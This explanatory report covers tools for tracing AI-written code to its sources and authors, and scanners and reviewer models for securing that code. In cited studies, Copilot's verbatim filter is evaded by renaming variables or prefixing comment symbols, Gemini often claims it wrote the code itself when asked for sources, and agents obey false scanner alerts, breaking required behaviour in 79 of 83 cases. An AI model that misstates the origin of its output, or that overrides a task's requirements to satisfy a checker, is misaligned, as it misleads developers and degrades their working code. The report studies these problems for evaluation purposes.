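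A Bloom filter saves more space because it doesn't store the pieces. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Each piece of existing code sets a few of them to 1, at positions calculated from the piece. To check new code, the filter calculates the positions for each piece and reports a match if all of those bits are 1. It never misses a piece that was added, but it occasionally reports a false match because other pieces set the same bits. It also can't show where a match came from.

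A filter's designers must set a minimum length for a match. If the minimum is too short, the filter will flag boilerplate, and if it is too long, the filter will miss short copies.

### What GitHub and Amazon offer

GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes Copilot's original filter, which from June 2022 let developers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. Developers who used it never saw what the blocked code had matched. GitHub (2023) then began testing code references, which show the matching repositories and their licenses.

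Copilot users now choose whether to "Block" or "Allow" suggestions that match public code. With "Block", most Copilot products check each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against public code, and hide the suggestion if they find "a match, or a near match". GitHub does not define a near match. With "Allow", developers see the suggestion and can look up the references.

The index covers all public repositories on GitHub, but not private ones or code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it may not include recent code. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

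| Copilot product | Does "Block" hide matches? | References to matching code |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions in an editor | Yes | In a log, if the developer accepts the suggestion unaltered |
| Chat | Yes | With the answer |
| Cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers | No | In the log of the agent's session |
| Command-line agent | No | Not on GitHub's list of products with references |
| Spark, which builds whole applications | No | None |

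The "Block" setting thus does the least for agents, which write the most code at a time. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced references for the cloud agent in February and stated that "Block" would only highlight matches in the agent's code. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, each of the cloud agent's commits links to the session log, so a team can still find a reference long after the merge.

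A reference doesn't prove that the model copied anything. GitHub's sample logs show matches for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that many people have solved in nearly the same way. One matching file has a GPL-3.0 license, which is copyleft, and another has no license that Copilot could identify. The URLs in the logs include a commit ID, which identifies the exact version of the matching file.

Amazon's assistant, Amazon Q Developer, keeps a similar log. AWS's *Using code references* explains that the log can show the license, the matching source and the fragment that matched. References are on by default in most editors. In Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, the assistant leaves out matching suggestions. AWS gives no minimum match length and doesn't describe its index. AWS says a reference includes information about the source the assistant "used to generate a recommendation",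 but a similarity check can't establish that the assistant used that source.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* ends support for the editor plugins on April 30, 2027 and directs users to Kiro, a newer tool built around agents. Kiro's *Code references* describes the same kind of log, but in Kiro it is off by default. The setting is labeled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that Kiro withholds matching code when the setting is off, though the documentation doesn't state this.

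### How renaming defeats an exact match

The function below is a version of the vulnerable file server from 2010:

```js
function serveFile(request, response) {
    const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
    const file = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
    response.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
}
```

It has 153 characters without spaces, so a filter that blocks exact matches of 150 or more would stop a copy. But JavaScript programmers often shorten `request` and `response`, and an assistant that follows a project's style may do the same:

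```js
function serveFile(req, res) {
    const uri = url.parse(req.url).pathname;
    const file = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
    res.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
}
```

The two versions now share at most 57 consecutive characters, so the filter lets the copy through with its path traversal flaw intact. A filter that counts matching pieces would do better, because 115 of the original's 149 five-character pieces also occur in the renamed copy.

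*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) was the first to demonstrate this problem in a real product. With blocking on, Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake that quickly calculates one divided by a square root. When the prompt used French variable names, Copilot wrote the function with French names. When the prompt began with Python's comment symbol, Copilot produced the original text with that symbol in front of every line.

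Copilot's filter was secret, so the researchers also built a stricter one. It stopped the model from generating any token that would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. They stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, which took up only 1.6 GB for 800 GB of text because it left out sequences that occurred just once. The models still produced close variants of memorized text, with changes to the spelling, punctuation or spacing.

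In a separate test without any filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many close copies of training text as exact copies. They counted an output as a close copy if its BLEU score was above 0.75, and they warn that a person might disagree with some of these classifications. Copilot's model and filter have both changed since 2022, and without a definition of "near match" it is unclear how much renaming would get copied code past the current filter.

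Later research has measured how much renaming impairs exact search and developed methods that handle it better. Most of these methods still cannot detect code that reproduces only the function of existing code, because the text is different.

### Searching the training data

If a model's developers publish its training data, other people can search that data for the likely source of an output. StarCoder, an open code model, came with two tools for this. The first, a Bloom filter of 50-character strings, quickly checks for overlap and takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data. If it reports a match, a developer can use the second, a text search, to find the file, its repository and its license. Neither tool distinguishes boilerplate from distinctive code.

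OLMoTrace looks for the longest exact matches between an open model's output and its training data. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.5 seconds per query, but every renamed variable breaks a match.

In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that tolerates renaming. A small model called SourceTracker turns each piece of code into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained it on fragments from a collection of 10 million snippets, half of them with renamed words, so that a fragment's vector would be close to that of the full snippet it came from. A database finds the 100 snippets with the closest vectors, and Winnowing then ranks these by how many hashes they share with the fragment. The team calls the combination HybridSourceTracker.

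They tested it by cutting fragments from 100,000 snippets and trying to find the snippet each one came from. Half of the fragments went through a renaming step, in which each frequent word had a 20% chance of becoming a random string. The score is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

*Q* is the set of fragments, and rank*ᵢ* is the position of the true source in the results for fragment *i*. A fragment scores 1 if its source comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and 0 if it doesn't appear.

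| Fragment length | Average number of lines | OLMoTrace | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 53.4% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

HybridSourceTracker usually ranked the true source first for fragments of about six lines or more, but no method was reliable for one or two lines. The comparison puts OLMoTrace at a small disadvantage because all the fragments went through the renaming step. Renaming can't explain most of the gap, since HybridSourceTracker's average score fell by only four points when the team raised the chance of renaming a word from 10% to 60%.

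HybridSourceTracker's main advantage over Winnowing alone is speed. Winnowing's search time grows in proportion to the number of snippets, while the vector search's time grows with the logarithm of that number. If a collection grows from 100,000 snippets to 10 billion, Winnowing takes about 100,000 times as long and the vector search about twice as long. Gurioli and colleagues estimate that the vector search would take milliseconds even with 100 billion snippets.

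But they didn't measure accuracy at that scale. Real training collections contain billions of snippets, and a larger collection has more near-duplicates that could outrank the true source. The fragments were also pieces of existing files with simulated renaming, not code that an assistant had written.

The test also didn't include any new code. HybridSourceTracker always returns its closest matches, so it would list possible sources even for a function that has none. When it failed to find the true source of a 60-token fragment, the snippets it returned had an average similarity rating of 2.2 from a language model, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (clearly derived). A developer would therefore need to compare the code before relying on a result.

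### Searching the web

Developers who use a commercial assistant usually can't search its training data, but they can ask a chatbot for its sources. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, tested this with older versions of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Copilot (a general chatbot, not GitHub's assistant). They chose tasks in six programming languages, and each task had a known solution on the web. Then they read the pages the chatbots linked to and judged whether any contained code that the chatbot's answer had likely come from.

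| | Bing Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one such link | 115 of 175 (66%) | 11 of 173 (6%) |
| Share of all links that qualified | 21% | 3% |

Gemini rarely linked to a plausible source, while Bing Copilot did so for most tasks but also included many other links. When the researchers asked Gemini for its sources, it often answered that it had written the code itself.

Even a good link doesn't prove where the code came from, because both chatbots seem to look for pages after writing it. Most code contains no clue to its source, but in one clear case, Bing Copilot's code contained a web address from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and one of the chatbot's links led to an identical snippet there.

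Many of the same researchers then built a tool that filters out the irrelevant links. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for GitHub Copilot that works in three steps:

1. It asks a language model with web access to find pages related to the generated code.
2. It extracts the code from each page and keeps the page only if its code is similar enough. Developers can measure similarity by the share of the generated code that a clone detector matches, by how often the same words occur in both pieces, or by both.
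3. It looks for a license in the repository's records, in a license file or on the page. For some sites it knows the answer in advance, such as Stack Overflow, where one license covers all posts.

The researchers tested it on 201 Java and Python tasks from two existing benchmarks. With the clone detector, about nine out of ten links that the tool displayed were relevant when the minimum match was 50%, and all were relevant when it was 80%.

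These high scores apply to very few links. The search returned 541 links before filtering, and the researchers judged only 43 highly relevant. Those 43 covered 37 pieces of generated code, even though an earlier search had found a relevant link for about half of the tasks. For most tasks, the tool showed nothing useful. The researchers couldn't measure how many true sources it missed, because nobody knows the true sources of generated code. They also didn't report how long a search takes.

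CodeGenLink correctly identified 223 of the 240 licenses it found (93%), but more than half of the links yielded no license, often because they led to blogs or tutorials. It also can't tell whether the code on a web page was AI-generated. As more AI-written code appears online, a search could increasingly find another model's output instead of an original.

### Licenses and security

These tools are more useful for attribution and licensing than for security. A developer who sees a GPL-3.0 license next to a match can credit the project and follow its license, or replace the code, without having to prove that the model copied it.

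A match helps with security only if the developer also learns that the matching code is vulnerable, but none of these tools checks matches against advisories. Copilot's log gives the address and license of the matching file, and Amazon's can also show the matching fragment. CodeGenLink displays a link and a possible license, and HybridSourceTracker can supply author and license details. Copilot's cloud agent checks a project's declared packages for known vulnerabilities and scans new code with CodeQL, but GitHub lists these checks separately from the search for public matches.

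Blocking could make security slightly worse. The filter hides well-tested public functions as well as flawed ones. If the assistant then suggests a renamed copy of the blocked code, the developer may get the same flaw without a reference to the original. A team that worries more about vulnerabilities than licenses is probably better off allowing matches and keeping the references.

Connecting matches to advisories looks feasible. If a Copilot reference pointed to a zlib file from before the fix for CVE-2016-9840, a program could use the commit ID in the address to tell that the file was vulnerable. This would be harder if the reference pointed to the copy in the Point Cloud Library, because the advisory covers only zlib. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, gives each file an identifier based on its contents, so identical copies in different projects share an identifier. A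 list of identifiers for known vulnerable files could therefore link many copies to the right advisory.

The developer would still have to check whether the assistant had reproduced the vulnerable lines or a harmless part of the file. This approach also can't help with code that never had an advisory, such as the file-server snippet.

Gurioli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't trace the output of a model whose training data is secret, which rules out most leading commercial assistants. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary doesn't let anyone search for a particular function. GitHub and CodeGenLink search public code instead of training data, so they can show that similar code exists but not that the model learned from it. This limitation matters much less for security than in disputes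 over authorship.

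## Records, watermarks and detectors that show which code an AI wrote

A match with public code doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the matching function. To establish authorship, a project can record the author when the code is written, a model's developer can build a hidden pattern into the model's output, or an analyst can later infer the author from the code's style.

### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

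The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced rules for AI-assisted code with version 7.0 in 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rules grew out of a 2025 meeting where Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, pushed for a written policy but did not commit to enforcing it.

Kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this trailer, because only a human can legally make that statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate trailer, "Assisted-by", discloses that an AI helped. The maintainers have weakened this second requirement in stages:

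| Stage in 2026 | What contributors disclose |
|---|---|
| Original rule | The agent and model, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` |
| By September | Only that they used a model, as in `Assisted-by: LLM` |
| October decision | How they made the patch, in an email and not in the commit |

Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, a proposal on the kernel's mailing list, complained that model names in the disclosure tags had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, but argued that reviewers would still know to be careful if the tags said only "LLM". Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed a version of that change and said that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

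Under the October decision, the tag requirement "will be removed" but maintainers still want to know how a contributor created a patch, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. Contributors would explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) calls the decision a proposal, while Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates it as the end of disclosure.

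Each change removed a different use of the tag. A reviewer deciding when to be careful needs only the word "LLM", but a security team that learns of a flaw typical of one model needs the model's name, which the second version no longer recorded. Cover letters aren't part of the git history, so after the October change a team would have to search old emails to find out whether AI helped with a particular commit.

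### Agent Trace: a record for each range of lines

A trailer covers a whole commit. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of the Cursor editor, defines a format for recording which lines an AI wrote. If an agent had written the vulnerable `get_file` function in the earlier example of an invoice service, its record might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
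  "id": "550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-12T14:30:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "a1b2c3d4..." },
  "tool": { "name": "cursor", "version": "2.4.0" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "invoices/files.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "<address of the saved conversation>",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101"
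      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 13,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e8a1b"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `vcs` field (for "version control system") identifies the commit, and `tool` names the program that made the record. Under `conversations`, the record links to the chat that produced the code and names the contributor, whose type can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". The `ranges` field gives the line numbers in that commit and a hash of the text. To find out who wrote a line, a developer runs `git blame`, opens the record for the resulting commit and file, and looks for the range that contains the line.

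For the company with 40 vulnerable functions, Agent Trace records would narrow the search from whole commits to the lines a particular model wrote. The team could also follow links in the records to the agent's saved sessions, if the vendor had kept them. Neither would show whether a function came from training data. The specification lists tracking this as a non-goal: "We don't track what training data influenced AI outputs." Because Agent Trace records only authorship provenance, the team would need the search tools to investigate source provenance.

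The draft is still rough. A record can be valid without naming a model or even a commit, and without the commit nobody can tell which version of the file the line numbers refer to. The specification's formal rules also require a two-part version number, such as "1.0", but its own examples use "0.1.0".

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommended in April that teams with coding agents assess tools that use the format. It mentioned early support from the agents Cline and OpenCode and listed git-ai, a tool for tracking AI-written code in git, as an implementation. The specification has no rule for where tools should store the records. One option is git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it, but git doesn't share notes with other copies of a project unless someone configures it to.

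### What later changes do to a record

Code rarely stays as it was when a tool recorded it. Trailers and Agent Trace records fail in different ways:

| Change | Trailer | Agent Trace record |
|---|---|---|
| Rebase, which replays commits on a newer version of the project and gives them new IDs | Survives, because the message moves too | Still has the old commit ID, unless a tool updates it |
| Squash merge | May disappear, or may end up covering human code too | Refers to commits that are no longer in the main history |
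| Copying into another file | Stays with the original commit | The hash still matches if the text is identical |
| Reformatting or editing by a person | `git blame` leads to the later commit | Same problem, and the hash no longer matches |

Cursor points out that Jujutsu, an alternative to git, gives each change an ID that stays the same through a rebase. For git, the specification lets toolmakers decide how to handle rebases and merges.

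The hash helps find code that has moved, but a match is weak proof that two passages are the same. The hash in Cursor's example has 32 bits, so among 100,000 recorded passages about one pair would match by accident.

Unlike commit trailers, line ranges could separate an agent's lines from those a developer changed before committing. A tool can do this only if it tracks both the agent's edits and the developer's. Otherwise, it may attribute every line to the agent or label the whole passage "mixed".

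### Why a signature doesn't make a record true

A developer can sign a record so that others can check whether anyone has altered it. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, goes further and publishes a hash of each prompt and edit on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Outsiders can then check that a record existed at a certain time, which key submitted it, and whether anyone later changed, reordered or deleted it.

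Signatures and blockchain entries can't show that a record was accurate when it was submitted, as Santos emphasizes, because someone can invent the contents beforehand. For instance, a developer might copy a function from a chatbot in a web browser and label it "human", and the signature and blockchain entry would both still be valid.

Santos suggests signing the data where it originates. If an assistant signed its own output, a developer could no longer invent a record of AI authorship, but could still delete the record to hide the assistant's work. Signatures are therefore better evidence that AI wrote some code than that a person did.

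### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a model leaves in its output so that a detector can recognize it later. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide all possible next tokens into a favored half and a disfavored half. The model leans toward the favored half whenever several tokens would fit. A person who doesn't know the key will choose favored tokens about half the time, so a detector that has the key can count them and calculate

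$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

*T* is the number of tokens and *G* is the number of favored ones. The result is how many standard deviations *G* lies above the average for unmarked text.

A model has fewer free choices of token in code than in prose. After `for i in range`, the next token is almost always an opening parenthesis, and a different one would probably break the program. Suppose a model picks a favored token 75% of the time when it has a free choice. In 200 tokens of prose, all freely chosen, it would produce about 150 favored tokens, and *z* would be 7.1. The chance of unmarked text scoring that high is less than one in a trillion. If only 40 of 200 tokens in code were free, the expected count would be 110 and *z* would be 1.4. About 9% of unmarked code would score at least as high. At that ratio, the code would have to be 5,000 tokens long to match the prose's score, and most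 functions are much shorter.

A model's free choices in code are mostly names, comments and layout, which people and formatting tools often change. If they replaced 20 of the 40 freely chosen tokens, *z* would fall to 0.7, too low to distinguish from chance. If the detector ignored spaces and line breaks, the watermark could survive simple reformatting, but the model would have even fewer places to put it.

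*Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another design, which embeds patterns of Unicode characters in the output. Invisible characters can cause errors in most parts of a program, so they are practical mainly in comments and quoted text, and a tool that strips unusual characters removes them. The paper describes watermarks as effective under controlled conditions but points out that someone has to build them into the generation process. Code without a watermark may therefore still come from an AI, because some models don't add one and people who run an open model themselves can switch it off.

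### Guessing the author from style

Detectors work without the cooperation of the model's developer. They learn from examples which coding patterns distinguish one source from another. In the samples that Guo and colleagues collected, for instance, Claude tended to use long variable names, and ChatGPT wrote longer programs than the other models.

| Study | What the detector had to decide | Accuracy | Baseline |
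|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, without comments | Which of 4 models | 92.7% | 25% |
| Guo and colleagues, with comments | Which of 4 models | 98.4% | 25% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | Which of 20 models | 86.0% | 5% |
| Rashidi | Human or model | 93% | 78% |
| Rashidi | Which of 7 models | 48% | 17% |

Guo and colleagues had four models solve 2,869 programming exercises in C, Go, Java and Python. Their detector turns a program into a list of numbers, estimates which part reflects the exercise and subtracts it, leaving mainly style. The subtraction raised accuracy only slightly, from 92.7% to 93.2% in a test on Java. The detector was also less reliable in a language it hadn't been trained on. After training on C, Go and Java, it was only 69.7% accurate on Python without comments. With comments, it was 93.5% accurate, probably because a model explains code in much the same way in every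 language.

Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 server programs from 20 models and trained a detector to identify which model wrote each one. The abstract reports 88.5% accuracy for 20 models, slightly higher than the figure in the results table. Accuracy was still 83.6% after a tool had shortened all the names in the programs, so the detector must have used deeper features, such as how data moves through the program. But the paper lists separate training times for the altered programs, which suggests that the detector was trained on code altered in the same way. In practice, the people training a detector would not know in advance how a developer would edit the code.

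The programs came from only 250 tasks, with ten attempts by each model, so the detector could have memorized typical answers. The team checked this with 500 programs for new tasks, and accuracy in a five-model test dropped by one or two percentage points.

Neither study included human-written code. These detectors always attribute a program to one of a fixed set of models, even if a person or a model outside that set wrote it.

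*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) included human code, but its samples made human and model code easy to tell apart. The 117 human samples came from Stack Overflow and averaged 14 lines, while the 411 model samples were mostly complete programs and averaged 50, so a detector could do well by measuring length alone. Always answering "model" would have been right 78% of the time. Rashidi acknowledges that someone could avoid detection just by reformatting the code.

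None of the three studies tested code that a person had edited or that a person and a model had written together. This is a serious gap because agents usually change existing files and often imitate the surrounding style. The published accuracies are for complete, unedited programs, and accuracy on an ordinary commit may be much lower.

Even 93% accuracy would be too low for accusing individual contributors. Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector classifies 93% of each kind correctly. It will correctly flag 93 AI-written patches and wrongly flag 63 human ones, so 40% of the patches it flags will be human-written. If AI wrote 900 of the patches instead, 40% of the patches it labeled human would be AI-written.

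### Should contributors have to disclose AI use?

Supporters of disclosure want to adapt their reviews to how the code was written. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, opposed removing the tag because it was already useful for many patches in his areas, and he wanted to know when a contributor had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly. In Rashidi's study, the models used modern protections more often than the Stack Overflow answers did, but they also put placeholder passwords and keys directly into the code more often. A reviewer could therefore check AI-written code first for such passwords and keys, and check code copied from old forum answers for outdated protections.

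Records also let people search for AI-written code later. LPAR objects that without the tag, it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a serious kernel defect. Georgia Tech's count of vulnerabilities from AI tools relied on such traces. *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, adds that later agents could read the saved conversations and avoid repeating mistakes. Cognition reports no test of this, and it sells products that would use the records.

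Critics reply that a tag is unreliable and unfair. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes a proposal by the kernel developer Jeff Layton to delete the requirement because not everyone followed it and its purpose was unclear. A participant in the *coding-assistants* thread argued that maintainers can't enforce the rule, since a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. Honest contributors then face extra suspicion while others avoid it. According to another reply in *coding-assistants*, however, maintainers will trust contributors less if they find out those contributors hid their use of AI.

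It is also hard to decide how much AI help requires a tag. A contributor to the *Documentation* thread asked whether the tag should apply when someone used a model to explore designs or find a bug but wrote the patch by hand.

Others think only the quality of the code should matter. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered objections to the October decision by comparing AI to compilers and text editors, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The comparison is a good argument for holding contributors responsible whatever tool they use. It is a weaker argument against keeping records, because developers often record which compiler version built a program in case that version turns out to have a bug.

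A simple AI tag will also become less informative as AI writes more of the code. If 95% of patches carry it, reviewers can't give all of them special attention. The model's name and version would still be useful for later searches, but the kernel project dropped those details first.

A project might partly reconcile the two sides by keeping detailed records but not showing them to reviewers. Reviewers would then judge the code on its merits, and a security team could still search the records after an incident. This wouldn't satisfy Kroah-Hartman, who wants the information during review.

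None of these works measures whether tagging reduces vulnerabilities or speeds up repairs. Kroah-Hartman describes his own experience, and Rashidi proposes reviews based on authorship but doesn't test them. A project could test the effect on reviews by showing the tag to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many known flaws each group finds. To test the effect on repairs, it could ask two teams to trace the same flaw through a large code base and give only one team the authorship records.

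## Scanning, security instructions and safer generation

Knowing who or what wrote a function doesn't remove its flaws. Developers can try to reduce flaws by checking the code an assistant writes, telling the assistant to write securely, or choosing a model whose training favored secure code. A method works if the code developers accept has fewer exploitable flaws and still does its job, and if false alarms are rare enough that people keep reading the alerts.

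Many studies measure only one of these things. A drop in scanner alerts, for instance, can mean that the code is safer, but it can also mean that the scanner no longer detects the flaws or that the program has stopped working.

### What remains after a scan

Two common static analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, miss about half or more of the flaws that people find in AI-written code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) examined 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, each written for a task that tests one particular weakness. Human reviewers found that weakness in 39% of them. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs (its recall), and 67% of its alerts were correct (its precision). Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%. These figures imply that CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe programs and Semgrep about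 32%.

Most everyday changes have no security flaw, so the results for a company would look different. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 changes, 100 of them vulnerable, and the scanners perform as they did in the study:

| Scanner | Flaws caught | Flaws left | False alarms | Correct share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34 | 66 | 96 | 26% |
| Semgrep | 54 | 46 | 287 | 16% |
| Either one | 58 | 42 | 329 | 15% |

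If the company fixes every vulnerability CodeQL catches, the vulnerable share of changes falls from 10% to 6.6%. CodeQL's precision drops from 67% to 26% because there are many more safe changes that it can wrongly flag. If an agent also edits all 130 flagged changes and breaks one in ten, 13 changes stop working.

Two scanners together catch fewer vulnerable programs than one would expect from their separate detection rates. In the study, one tool flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs and the other flagged 54%, but both flagged the same 30%, so together they caught 58%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have caught about 70%.

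The example is only a rough guide, because recall depends heavily on the type of flaw. The study's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers', but their recall and precision figures imply about 68% and 63%.

### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | How it works | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|
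| Static analysis | Searches source code for risky patterns, or traces a visitor's data to a risky function | Missing permission checks and design errors |
| Secret detection | Searches for text that looks like a password or access key | Secrets in an unfamiliar format |
| Composition analysis | Looks up declared packages in vulnerability databases | Copied code and flaws nobody has reported |
| Dynamic testing | Runs the program and attacks it | Flaws that need an input or a login the test doesn't use |
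| Review by a second model | Has a language model read the change, sometimes with the surrounding code | Flaws that depend on rules nobody told the model |

The function below would pass most of these checks:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
def show_invoice(number):
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (number,)).fetchone()
```

The code uses a prepared statement, so it resists SQL injection, and it contains no passwords. But a visitor who changes the number in the web address can read another customer's invoice. A pattern scanner has no dangerous line to match, because the flaw is a missing check and the code doesn't show who may read which invoice.

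A dynamic test could find the flaw by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice, but someone has to think of that test. A reviewing model might flag the problem if it is given the rule or infers it. Design errors can be even harder to find because the code may do exactly what the specification requires, as when a company decides that a birth date is enough to reset a password.

A check can also flag the wrong thing. A secret detector might have reported the database key in Moltbook's public code, but the real flaw was the missing access rules.

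### Scanner alerts and real attacks

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for Python, with separate security checks. They used three sets of Python tasks. Security tests decided which SecEvalPlus programs were insecure, working exploits did so for BaxBench, and a language model judged the RiskyPy programs. These are the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models they tested:

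| Tasks | Programs that were insecure | Insecure programs with an alert | Programs with an alert that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

Scanner recall ranges from 4% to 94% because the tasks differ so much. Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognizable pattern in the code's text, while RiskyPy includes only tasks where a scanner had flagged a model's solution. On BaxBench, alerts were not a useful sign of exploitability, since programs with an alert were slightly less likely to be exploitable than working programs in general. The researchers didn't test CodeQL, which traces data through a program more thoroughly, because they needed scanners fast enough to run after every line.

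The choice of scanner can reverse a study's conclusion. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code generated from an ordinary prompt with code from a prompt that asked for security. The scanner CodeQL found 37 kinds of weakness in the ordinary code and 29 in the code from the security prompt, which suggests that asking for security helped. Snyk Code found 10 and 12, which suggests that it didn't. These figures count kinds of weakness, so they don't show how many flaws the code contained.

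### When an agent obeys a false alarm

Agents tend to change working code in response to false alarms, which developers often ignore. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method called Steering, which runs Semgrep after each line a model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

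On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Having the model criticize and revise its own code without a scanner did almost as well (63.5%) but produced about eleven times as much text. The small difference between the two methods means little because security judgments on these tasks are uncertain; two human experts who labeled the same 50 programs agreed on only 66% of them.

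Steering did harm on BaxBench. The tasks required each server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which lets other machines connect to it, and Semgrep has a rule against this. Although the prompt told the models to follow the scanner's advice only if it didn't conflict with the task, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically made the server unreachable.

| DeepSeek on BaxBench | Without Steering | With Steering |
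|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Application works | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Works and is secure | 38.9% | 28.6% |

Counting only successful attacks would have made this look like an improvement, and relying on the scanners would have been similarly misleading. On RiskyPy, four scanner-guided methods significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

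Results also depended on how much code a fix affected. Replacing an unsafe XML reader with a safe one is a small, local change, and DeepSeek solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2 cases. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, often requires restructuring the program. DeepSeek managed this in 21 of 33 cases and broke nothing, while the older Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23. Teams that send alerts to an agent should therefore leave out rules that conflict with the task and run functional tests after every fix.

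### Review by a second model

A language model can judge whether code makes sense in its context, which a pattern scanner can't. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight leading models on a test built from 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine major systems, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol caught the most.

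The software around the model also affected recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered it by 8.3 points, mostly because the tool abstained more often, while a security harness from Anthropic raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost. But recall doesn't measure false alarms, and a tool that reports less may be easier to work with.

General code reviewers do less well, though the tests cover all kinds of bugs. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that the strongest systems detected about a third of known defects and that Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), reviewers including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review identified about 40% of the issues.

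Models have become better at repairing AI-written code as well. The study of shared ChatGPT conversations gave newer models the 56 confirmed vulnerabilities it had found:

| Model | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 |

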